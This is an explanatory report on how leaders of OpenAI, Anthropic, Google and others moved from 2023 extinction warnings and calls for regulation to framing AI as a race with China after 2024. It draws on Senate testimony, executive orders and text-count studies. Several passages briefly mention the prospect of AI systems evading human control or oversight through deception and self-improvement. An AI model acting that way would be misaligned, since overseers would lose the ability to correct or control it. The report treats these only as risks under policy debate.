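# How AI company leaders moved from extinction warnings to competition with China and national security after 2024

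## What AI leaders said in 2023 and what changed in Washington

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2023 the heads of several of them warned that AI could cause human extinction, and some asked governments to oversee it. By 2025 many of them talked mainly about beating China, building data centers and power plants, and avoiding rules that would slow the United States down. After the 2024 election, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, who had ordered safety reporting for the largest models, and made AI dominance official policy.

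### The extinction statement and OpenAI's proposal

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Three of them ran leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as signatories.

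The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed the statement, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, found no signatories from Amazon.

The Center deliberately kept the text short so that people who disagreed about much else could still sign it. Signing it therefore committed them to very little. The sentence gives no probability of extinction, no account of how it would come about, and no policy. Someone could sign it and consistently favor a treaty, a licensing system, or a faster American program. So an executive who signed in 2023 and spoke about beating China in 2025 has not, strictly speaking, retracted anything. The signatures do show that the heads of three leading laboratories were willing to publicly use the word "extinction" about their own product.

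OpenAI had gone further eight days earlier, the same month Altman testified before the Senate. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they made three proposals.

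- The leading developers should coordinate. Major governments might fold the existing efforts into one project, or everyone might agree to limit how much AI capability at the frontier could grow in a year.
- An international authority should police the most powerful systems, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests, and restrictions on deployment and security. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this enforceable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries could follow.
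- Researchers needed to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three authors called an open question.

These were large requests, and a binding cap on capability growth would have applied to OpenAI too. But OpenAI also wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to build models below the threshold without licenses or audits, and it rated the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other Internet technologies. In practice, it was asking for strict control of systems that did not yet exist and light regulation of the products it was selling. This is part of why people were suspicious of the warnings from the start. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 essay in the newsletter Obsolete, describes the common charge that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products or to postpone regulation indefinitely.

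In May 2023 OpenAI also addressed why anyone should build superintelligence at all, given the risks. It cited the expected benefits and argued that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because costs fall every year, the number of builders keeps growing, and a ban would need something close to global surveillance. OpenAI used the premise that somebody will build superintelligence anyway to argue for international oversight, and named no rival country. The argument comes back later in a different form, since the same premise also supports the case for racing.

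### Who the speakers are, and who never gave the warnings

Six executives appear throughout this history: Altman; Amodei; Hassabis; Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google; Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla; and Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which releases the Llama models. They started with different positions on AI.

Altman's statements about extinction have been inconsistent. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a November 2023 interview, six months after signing the extinction statement, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Obsolete notes that his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. Amodei's emphasis also shifted. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay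 on how well things might go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", though Obsolete still described him as the most worried of the executives apart from Musk.

Musk had been warning about existential risk from AI for over a decade. In an article on Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 election, TIME reported that Musk put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 percent and had supported a California safety bill that most of the industry opposed. Musk was also one of Trump's most prominent backers.

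Asked about the downsides of AI on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2023, Pichai answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The correspondent's voice-over then tied the remark to disinformation and fake images, but it isn't clear whether Pichai meant only those problems.

Zuckerberg never joined in the warnings. *Obsolete*, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone his warnings down. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to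 a microwave oven in a 2023 profile and said he had never worried about it. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.

Obsolete uses this list to argue against the theory that extinction talk is a Big Tech marketing device. If the talk served the largest companies, more of their leaders should have taken it up, but Musk was the only current head of one who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. That argument seems right about the largest companies, although a young company looking for investors and recruits might gain from dramatic claims in a way that Amazon would not. The list also matters for measuring change, because Zuckerberg and Huang had no extinction warnings to abandon. If people like them became more prominent in AI policy after 2024, the industry would sound different even if no individual had changed position.

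### Existential framing and race framing

In this report, existential framing means public language that presents advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. OpenAI used it in its 2023 proposal: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive." Race framing means public language that presents AI policy as a contest the United States must win, usually against China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with this framing: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race."

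Some speakers both warn about AI's dangers and call for the US to stay ahead of China, sometimes in the same speech or interview. In a June 2024 podcast interview, Trump called AI's capabilities "alarming" and also said "We have to take the lead over China", according to TIME. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is a clearer example, though he made the two points in separate appearances. In May 2023 he called AI an "existential risk", meaning that very many people could be harmed or killed. In November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that a lead of even a few months over China could bring "a very, very profound advantage".

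Whether extinction warnings fit with calls to compete with China depends largely on which danger the speaker has in mind. Schmidt has mostly stressed misuse, in which a hostile person or government turns a powerful system against others. On this view, the danger is a reason to hurry, because it helps if a responsible country builds such systems first. Who builds them first matters much less if the main threat is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Hurrying then leaves less time to solve the problem. Obsolete makes roughly this connection, placing people on a spectrum from racing China to shutting everything down.

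A reader can learn more from what a speaker asks for, and which of the two framings they use to justify it, than from counting words like "China" or "extinction".

### The federal calendar

The main federal events between the two periods were these.

- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government.
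- November 5, 2024: Trump defeats Vice President Kamala Harris, having promised to repeal Biden's order.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes the order on his first day in office.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States and calls for an action plan within 180 days.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the plan, under the title "Winning the Race".

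Biden's order is the closest the federal government came to acting on the 2023 warnings. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), also covered civil rights, workers and privacy, among other subjects. The part aimed at frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense. Companies had to report to the government their training runs for "dual-use foundation models", who held the finished models and how the holders protected them, and the results of tests in which staff or outsiders deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Until officials wrote a better definition, this duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it learned mainly from biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

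The order's definition of a dual-use model included three dangers as examples: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception. A presidential order therefore listed loss of control as a danger within six months of the extinction statement. Biden also wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and he counted safeguards as well as technical advances as part of leadership.

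By December 2023 Trump had promised to repeal the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "radical leftwing ideas". His running mate, J.D. Vance, regarded industry warnings as a ploy to bring in rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents", a charge he repeated at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Company leaders who followed Republican politics could see well before the election how a Trump administration might receive a request for regulation. But Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told TIME it would not surprise him if Trump kept some of the order's core national security provisions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also thought parts of Biden's approach might survive, and he expected things to go well if Musk was making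 suggestions on AI. Hendrycks was not neutral about Musk, since he advised Musk's company xAI on safety.

The revocation had little to do with AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancels 78 orders and memoranda, and its stated reasons concern diversity programs, immigration and climate rules. The reasoning on AI came three days later in the replacement order, printed in the Federal Register (2025). That order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of AI dominance. It is just over a page long, does not mention safety risks, and puts no duties on developers.

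The Action Plan set out the policy in three parts, on faster innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Good Morning America (2025) counted more than 90 recommended federal actions. They include quicker permits for data centers, more electricity generation, tighter enforcement of export controls (limits on selling advanced chips to China and other countries), and less federal AI funding for states whose AI rules the government considers burdensome. The plan's introduction refers to "competitors" without naming China, but later passages compare American and Chinese power grids and propose to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the whole document as being about a race with China, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

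Even so, the plan keeps more of the older concerns than its title suggests. In it, the White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommended a research program on interpreting and controlling them. It also wanted government experts to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These are catastrophic risks, a category that also includes extinction. But Biden had required reports from developers, while the new plan called for testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The White House also justified the research on control without citing extinction, arguing that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and that solving this problem would let the United States get more out of AI.

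### What needs explaining

The rest of this history covers what changed in company leaders' public language and why. There are four main explanations. The leaders may have changed their minds about the danger. They may have adapted to a government that wanted to hear about winning. Commercial pressure may have made warnings and requests for regulation more damaging to their companies. Or the change may be smaller than it looks, because much of the race argument predates 2024 and many of the warnings continued after it.

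The timing alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Altman and Amodei were both sounding more optimistic before November 2024, which is evidence that the election result wasn't the only cause. They could still have been anticipating a change in policy, since Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order was almost a year old by then. A month after the election, Obsolete attributed the founders' shift toward optimism to investors, lawyers and above all the fear of regulation as their companies grew, while allowing that their views might also have sincerely changed. About a year earlier, an employee at one of the companies had told Obsolete's author that the concern in private was "usually" quite genuine. Any explanation also has to account for several of these leaders returning to public warnings in 2026, while Trump was still in office.

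## How much the language changed

The fairest test of whether AI leaders changed their language is to compare what one person said in the same kind of setting before and after the 2024 election. Sam Altman's Senate testimony comes closest to allowing this comparison. He testified as head of OpenAI on May 16, 2023 and again on May 8, 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had not appeared before Congress in between.

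### Altman's two Senate hearings

In 2023 Altman asked senators for regulation in his opening statement. He said that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He suggested that the government might impose licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing any model above a certain level of capability. He said his written testimony also covered safety requirements for the most powerful models, ways of keeping those requirements up to date, and global coordination.

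Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham discussed a national AI regulator, and Altman supported the idea, according to *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The news outlet Cheddar put his call for a new agency in its headline. He also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models. GeekWire (2023) noted that these companies included OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

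Altman's opening statement did not mention extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, raised it by reading out Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his "biggest nightmare". Altman gave a long and mostly hopeful answer about employment. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of the industry, told the senators that he doubted jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. PYMNTS quoted Altman as telling the hearing that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". This warning was vague and much milder than the extinction statement he signed two weeks later.

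Altman's 2025 testimony differed from his 2023 testimony, and its written and spoken versions differed from each other. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the senators that a bright future depended on making sure "an American-led version of AI", built on democratic values, "prevails over an authoritarian one". He did not name China. Much of the document concerns what AI will soon be able to do and the chips, energy and data centers it will need. He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that he had announced alongside Trump, and a program to help other countries build data centers in return for investing in Stargate. He gave safety one short paragraph, writing that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He treated safety as OpenAI's responsibility and asked the government for no rules, although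 he expected AGI to arrive before Trump left office.

Altman left out even that paragraph when he spoke. The transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, shows that he put his script aside because the chairman's remarks had inspired him, and told a story about learning to program in his attic bedroom in St. Louis. He talked about American leadership and abundant energy but did not mention safety, risk or China.

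Altman was more specific about regulation when senators questioned him. Lima-Strong reported that he repeatedly rejected particular proposals and said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if developers had to vet their systems before release. Asked about a milder idea, having the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it," but added that it could be helpful. He later favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

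### How much the setting explains

Blumenthal's hearing was called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and he presented it as the first in a series of hearings for writing those rules. In his opening remarks, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and mentioned China only in passing. The 2025 hearing, before the Commerce Committee, was called "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying "America has to beat China in the AI race". He attacked Biden's executive order and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing and official guidance. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China but still wanted NIST to write standards.

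The other witnesses also differed. In 2023 Altman testified with Marcus, who wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, and Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive who wanted rules for particular uses of AI but opposed regulating the technology itself. In 2025 the other three witnesses came from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and none had a reason to press him about his worst fear.

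Altman agreed with the chairman at both hearings. In 2023 Blumenthal proposed independent testing labs that would publish something like nutrition labels for AI models, and Altman called it a great idea. In 2025 Cruz contrasted American freedom with European regulation, and Altman said he didn't want to live in Europe either. Some of the difference in tone therefore comes from what each committee wanted to talk about rather than from a change in Altman.

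The setting explains less of what he said about policy. A license is a form of government approval before release, so in 2023 he had proposed to the senators roughly what he called disastrous in 2025. When asked about NIST, he could also easily have backed something much weaker than licensing, with at least one senior senator on his side, but he was lukewarm.

Altman's reversal may have been smaller than it appears. In 2023 he proposed rules only for models above a threshold, and he said only that the government "might consider" them. The summary of the 2025 exchange mentions no threshold, so he may have been rejecting a broader rule. His support for regulation also had limits in 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from the week after the first hearing with the headline "OpenAI May Leave the EU if Regulations Bite". Altman was already willing to push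 back against the draft European rules while supporting hypothetical rules in Washington. Still, in 2025 he did not offer the senators even the narrower rule for powerful models, which looks like a real change of position.

### The submissions to the White House

Companies choose their subjects more freely in written filings. In early 2025 the government asked for public comments on what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI and Google responded on March 13, and Anthropic sent its recommendations the same month.

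Abiri quotes both OpenAI and Google. On the first page of its document, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". On the second page of its own, Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI's line plainly frames AI development as a race with China. Google's is vaguer because it mentions a competition but names no opponent.

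How far OpenAI appears to have moved depends on which document one reads. Its May 2023 proposal on superintelligence named no rival country. The March filing to the White House used harsher language about China than Altman's prepared Senate testimony two months later. Altman spoke only of "an authoritarian" version of AI, although the committee's chairman was demanding victory over China.

Abiri chose these two quotations to support his argument that governments and companies use national security to justify dropping safety rules, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He presents them as companies echoing Vice President Vance. They are good evidence that both companies put competition near the start of their case, but they don't reliably indicate how much either wrote about catastrophic risk, because a company can open with China and still ask for safety testing later. His general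 remark about "major AI companies" relies on OpenAI and Google, so it shouldn't be applied to Anthropic.

### Fourteen essays by seven leaders

Researchers have tried twice to measure changes in this kind of language more systematically. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied essays, op-eds, prepared remarks and book chapters by people with power over how companies fund and build AI. He uses "techno-supremacy" to mean excessive trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. He began with 19 executives and investors, found 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017, and chose two texts by each of the seven authors who had written most on the subject.

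| Author | Role in March 2025 | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | November 2023 | October 2024 |
| Marc Andreessen | Investor | June 2023 | October 2023 |
| Vinod Khosla | Investor | September 2017 | September 2024 |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | January 2020 | February 2025 |
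| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| Hemant Taneja | Investor | March 2018 | January 2022 |

Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences in each text. Some labels count toward techno-optimism, such as predicting a utopia or treating technology as the main engine of progress. Others count against it, such as admitting a risk or proposing a solution that doesn't depend on technology. He counted the labels per thousand words and gave double weight to those he considered most important. For example, six "engine of progress" sentences in a 2,000-word essay are three per thousand words, which doubles to six points. The final score is the points for techno-optimism minus the points against it. A second measure shows how one-sided a text is, from 0 if all the points are on one side to 0.5 if the two sides are equal.

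Five of the seven authors became more techno-optimist between their two texts, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Suleyman moved the other way after the launch of ChatGPT. The range of scores also widened, and both the highest and the lowest date from late 2023 or later.

Only Pichai's second text was published after the November 2024 election, so the study can't show what effect the election had. Pérez-Urbina nevertheless calls Trump's victory a pivotal moment when he explains the trend. It may have been, but six of the seven authors he studied had finished writing by then. Something else must explain their optimism, though they may have been partly influenced by anticipating the result.

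The study also compares texts published at uneven intervals. Khosla's are seven years apart and Altman's are two months apart, so it does not compare Altman in 2023 with Altman in 2025. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that differences between texts published close together may reflect the audience and the occasion more than a change in conviction.

A bigger problem here is that he wasn't measuring extinction warnings or talk of a race, and none of his labels covers China or any other rival. Altman's July 2024 op-ed, in which he asked whether democracies or authoritarian governments would control AI, scored as only moderately techno-optimist, while Altman's September essay about coming prosperity scored near the top. Ranking the two by how much they framed AI as a race would probably have reversed the order.

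The scoring can also count a safety argument as optimism. A sentence admitting a risk counts one point against techno-optimism, and a sentence proposing a technical fix counts two points for it. If an executive warned that AI might escape human control and then called for research on controlling it, those two sentences would raise the score. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risks and then justified or resolved them in a techno-optimist way. The exception, an Andreessen manifesto, acknowledged no concerns. The scores are therefore much less useful for tracking whether warnings went away than for tracking enthusiasm.

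In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Of the 19 leaders on Pérez-Urbina's list, 18 did not sign, which he reads as disagreement with the safety-first view of the time. But four of the leaders on his list, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement two months later, so they evidently objected to pausing more than to the warning. Almost none of the 19 publicly supported a pause even at the height of the warnings, which matters when comparing 2023 with 2025.

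### Counting words on OpenAI's website

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studies one company, OpenAI, in more depth. It uses 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, from December 2015 to July 2025, and counts groups of related words by year. The group "safe", for instance, includes "safety" and "safely".

Their figures for 2025 cover only part of the year. The last column below shows them as a yearly rate, calculated by multiplying by 12/7, which assumes they include all of July.

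| Word group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July | 2025, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 |
| alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 |
| responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 | 63 |
| governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 | 9 |

At that rate, OpenAI used "safe" about 20 percent less often in 2025 than in 2024, but about 44 percent more often than in 2023. If the collection effectively stops at the beginning of July, the yearly rate is 644 and the fall from 2024 is 6 percent. On either assumption, OpenAI was writing about safety more in 2025 than in 2023, when its chief executive signed the extinction statement.

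Use of the word "governance" followed a different pattern. Its rate in 2025 was about half the 2024 rate and roughly a quarter of the 2023 rate. The decline fits Altman's retreat from licensing. Most of it came between 2023 and 2024, largely before the election. But the numbers are so small that a few long articles could account for them. The word can also refer to a company's own board, and OpenAI had an unusual amount to explain about its board after the directors dismissed Altman and then reinstated him in November 2023.

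These totals are hard to compare across years because Wilfley and colleagues did not divide them by the number of articles or words OpenAI published each year. If the company had published 60 articles in 2023 and 120 in 2024, for example, the 384 and 687 uses of "safe" would come to 6.4 and 5.7 per article, a slight decline rather than a surge. The fall in 2025 could likewise reflect fewer or shorter articles.

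Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, because researchers who train software by trial and error use it for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The meaning of "safe" also varies, though less sharply. In 2019 OpenAI used it for Safety Gym, a set of test environments for such programs, and in 2024 for a committee and for commitments on child safety. A post about protecting children from a product counts the same as one about humanity losing control of a superintelligence. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have many reasons to write about product safety, so growth in the word's use may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

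Counting posts by OpenAI's own labels gives another slightly different result. Thirteen news posts carried a safety label in 2023, ten in 2024 and eleven by the middle of 2025, which put 2025 on course for the highest total of the three years. But OpenAI has relabeled at least one older post, so even this count depends on which labels were in place when the researchers looked.

Wilfley and colleagues mainly studied whether talk of safety had crowded out talk of ethics, a word they found in only 16 of the 424 articles. Their counts show that OpenAI kept using the vocabulary of safety after the election. But none of the nine word groups in their main table refers to China, competition or extinction. It would take a different count to show whether the company stopped describing AI as a threat to human survival or started describing it as a weapon against a rival.

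### What the evidence covers

OpenAI is the only company for which several kinds of evidence support a definite answer. Its position on regulation changed a great deal, from inviting licensing to opposing approval before release, and by March 2025 it was naming the Chinese Communist Party as a competitor. Its use of safety language on its website changed far less, and Altman still talked about risk elsewhere in 2025. It is therefore hard to say that OpenAI simply stopped talking about risk, but Altman mostly stopped giving it to lawmakers as a reason for new laws.

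The evidence on Google is thinner. Pichai's January 2020 op-ed was titled "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI". His February 2025 article about the Paris summit was titled "A golden age of innovation", though in it he still wanted policy to address risks "without stymying innovation". Pérez-Urbina scored the first as slightly skeptical of techno-optimism and the second as strongly in favor. Two articles five years apart can't show whether Pichai's position changed in 2021, in 2023 after ChatGPT, or in 2025.

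For Anthropic, the essay study compares Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy, the most skeptical outlier among the 14 texts, with his 2024 essay on AI's benefits. Both came before the election, and the 2023 remarks were a speech about safeguards at a safety summit, so the contrast partly reflects the texts' different purposes. Pérez-Urbina found no eligible texts by Musk or Hassabis, who mostly express their views in interviews and on social media. Zuckerberg was on his list of 19 but not among the seven. The two text studies therefore do not measure change for the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

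No study appears to have counted how often these leaders warned of extinction, or called for beating China, in their speeches, interviews and testimony before and after November 2024. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, describes large-scale research on the subject as still "relatively small", and the earlier work it reviews deals mainly with newspapers and academic journals. A proper count would need to include spoken remarks, since Musk and Hassabis make most of their comments that way, and to adjust for how much each person said each year. It would also need to record who was asking the questions, because Altman's two hearings suggest that this alone could make a large difference.

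## The view that leaders changed their minds

The simplest explanation for Altman's retreat from licensing, and for the wider change in how AI leaders talked, is that their beliefs changed. By 2025 they had two years of experience with ChatGPT and its rivals, and they had learned more about Chinese companies. They may have decided that AI was less dangerous than they had feared, or that a Chinese lead was more likely or more dangerous. The first belief would give them less reason to want strict rules, and the second could make them want to hurry even if AI seemed as dangerous as ever.

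### Altman's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company wrote after releasing its o1 reasoning model, gives the fullest account of why the danger might look smaller. OpenAI "used to view" the arrival of AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were right, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from weaker ones. At best, they could practice for it by treating the weaker systems with outsized caution. OpenAI's example was GPT-2, a language model that it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use.

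OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", reasoning that developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens, and that the public gets time to adjust.

*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) made the case for a general audience that June. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning accelerating progress toward superintelligence, and that so far it was much less weird than one would expect. He said people quickly get used to each new ability and start wondering about the next one. In his view, progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve", so living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would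 be getting rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

Altman also wrote that society is "resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". The remark was part of a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act toward what people collectively want over the long term. Only then should the industry make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he cited society's resilience in support of this second step. The Future of Life Institute combined the "manageable" and "resilient" phrases as a sign that he had tempered his earlier warnings, such as his 2023 remark about "lights out for all of us". His tone had certainly softened, but he wasn't claiming that a resilient society could cope with an unaligned superintelligence.

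Critics found the essay too comforting. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarized its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair, because Altman warned that even a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, where he argued that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

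It is also doubtful that Altman's belief in gradual release was new. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote in January that OpenAI "continue[s] to believe" in it. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called it one of the company's best decisions ever and said it had been controversial when OpenAI adopted it. ChatGPT came out six months before he signed the extinction statement and asked senators to consider licensing, so he believed in gradual release while he was giving the warnings. His confidence that it had worked could have changed by 2025.

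### His explanation for dropping licensing

At the TED conference on April 11, 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman whether he still supported an agency that would license AI projects. Altman said he no longer thought it was quite the right proposal because he had "learned more about how the government works," according to the transcript published by The Singju Post.

Altman changed his mind about government rather than AI. He said his views had "evolved" on where the big risks would appear, but he did not say that the danger had shrunk. He listed new kinds of bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and self-improving models that lead to "some sort of loss of control". He still wanted external safety testing for very advanced models, and suggested that the companies might design the framework for it themselves.

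At his Senate hearing four weeks later, he rejected mandatory vetting. The two statements are consistent if he wanted companies to organize testing without the government requiring it. He never explained to Anderson what he had learned about government, or why companies would hold back a profitable model that failed a voluntary test. He came closest to giving a reason when he said that people who approached AI with fear rather than caution would lose out to others who used it better.

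### Whether the evidence justified more optimism

Altman mainly pointed to experience. When Anderson asked about departures from OpenAI's safety team, Altman replied that about 10 percent of the world used its systems and that he was proud of the safety record. Anderson objected that a track record wasn't the issue when the technology's power was growing exponentially. "No, it kind of is," Altman said in Coconote's version of the exchange, *AI Future and Ethics*, though he agreed that the stakes would rise.

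Anderson had the stronger argument. Two years of heavy use without a catastrophe is good evidence about the systems people were using, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the people who warned of extinction in 2023 were mostly worried about far more capable systems. Pessimists and optimists would both have predicted no catastrophe by early 2025, so the absence of one shouldn't have changed either group's views much.

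The evidence that progress is gradual could justify a larger change. Suppose someone in 2023 thought a sudden jump and a gradual climb equally likely, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent after a jump and 5 percent after a climb. Their overall estimate would be 12.5 percent. If two years of steady progress convinced them that a jump was only 20 percent likely, the estimate would fall to 8 percent:

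0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

These illustrative numbers show how a person could sincerely become less worried even if nobody had discovered how to control a superintelligence. The most important figure, 5 percent, is low only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and by early 2025 nobody could test that on systems more capable than people. OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It reported some encouraging results, including using o1's reasoning to improve the model's own alignment, but wrote that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

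It is also unclear whether OpenAI learned the right lesson from GPT-2, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the feared harm never arrives. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi argued that it would be very dangerous to conclude that withholding the model was foolish without understanding exactly why it was a mistake.

Some of what Altman wrote should have made him more worried. In January he said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which leaves less time to solve alignment. In a June essay he described researchers using AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. Gradual release is supposed to protect people by giving them time to learn from one system before the next arrives. If a decade of progress fits into a month, they won't have that time,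 even if progress is smooth. Altman did not address this in the essay.

### DeepSeek and the American lead

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. American companies had led in this kind of model. R1 was competitive and cheap to use, and days later Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value in one day, according to Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025).

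Much of the alarm concerned a training cost of about $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that this figure was for a different model that DeepSeek had reported in December, which performed at about the level of GPT-4. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out the cost of research, experiments, algorithms and data. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could get close to the American frontier with less money than many had assumed, though not that anyone could do so for $5.6 million.

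Amodei was less alarmed by DeepSeek than the markets were. In a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he wrote that the company had produced a model close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older". Amodei (2025), *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, dismissed many claims about the threat to American leadership as "greatly overstated". He reasoned that researchers constantly find ways to get more from the same computing power. Such improvements "shift the curve", he wrote in a passage quoted by Willison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If a new method halves the cost of a given result, a company can keep the savings or spend the same money on a better model. As long as companies choose better models, the number of chips they have still matters. Amodei therefore expected the period in which several companies could build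 good reasoning models to be short, and thought R1 strengthened the case for export controls.

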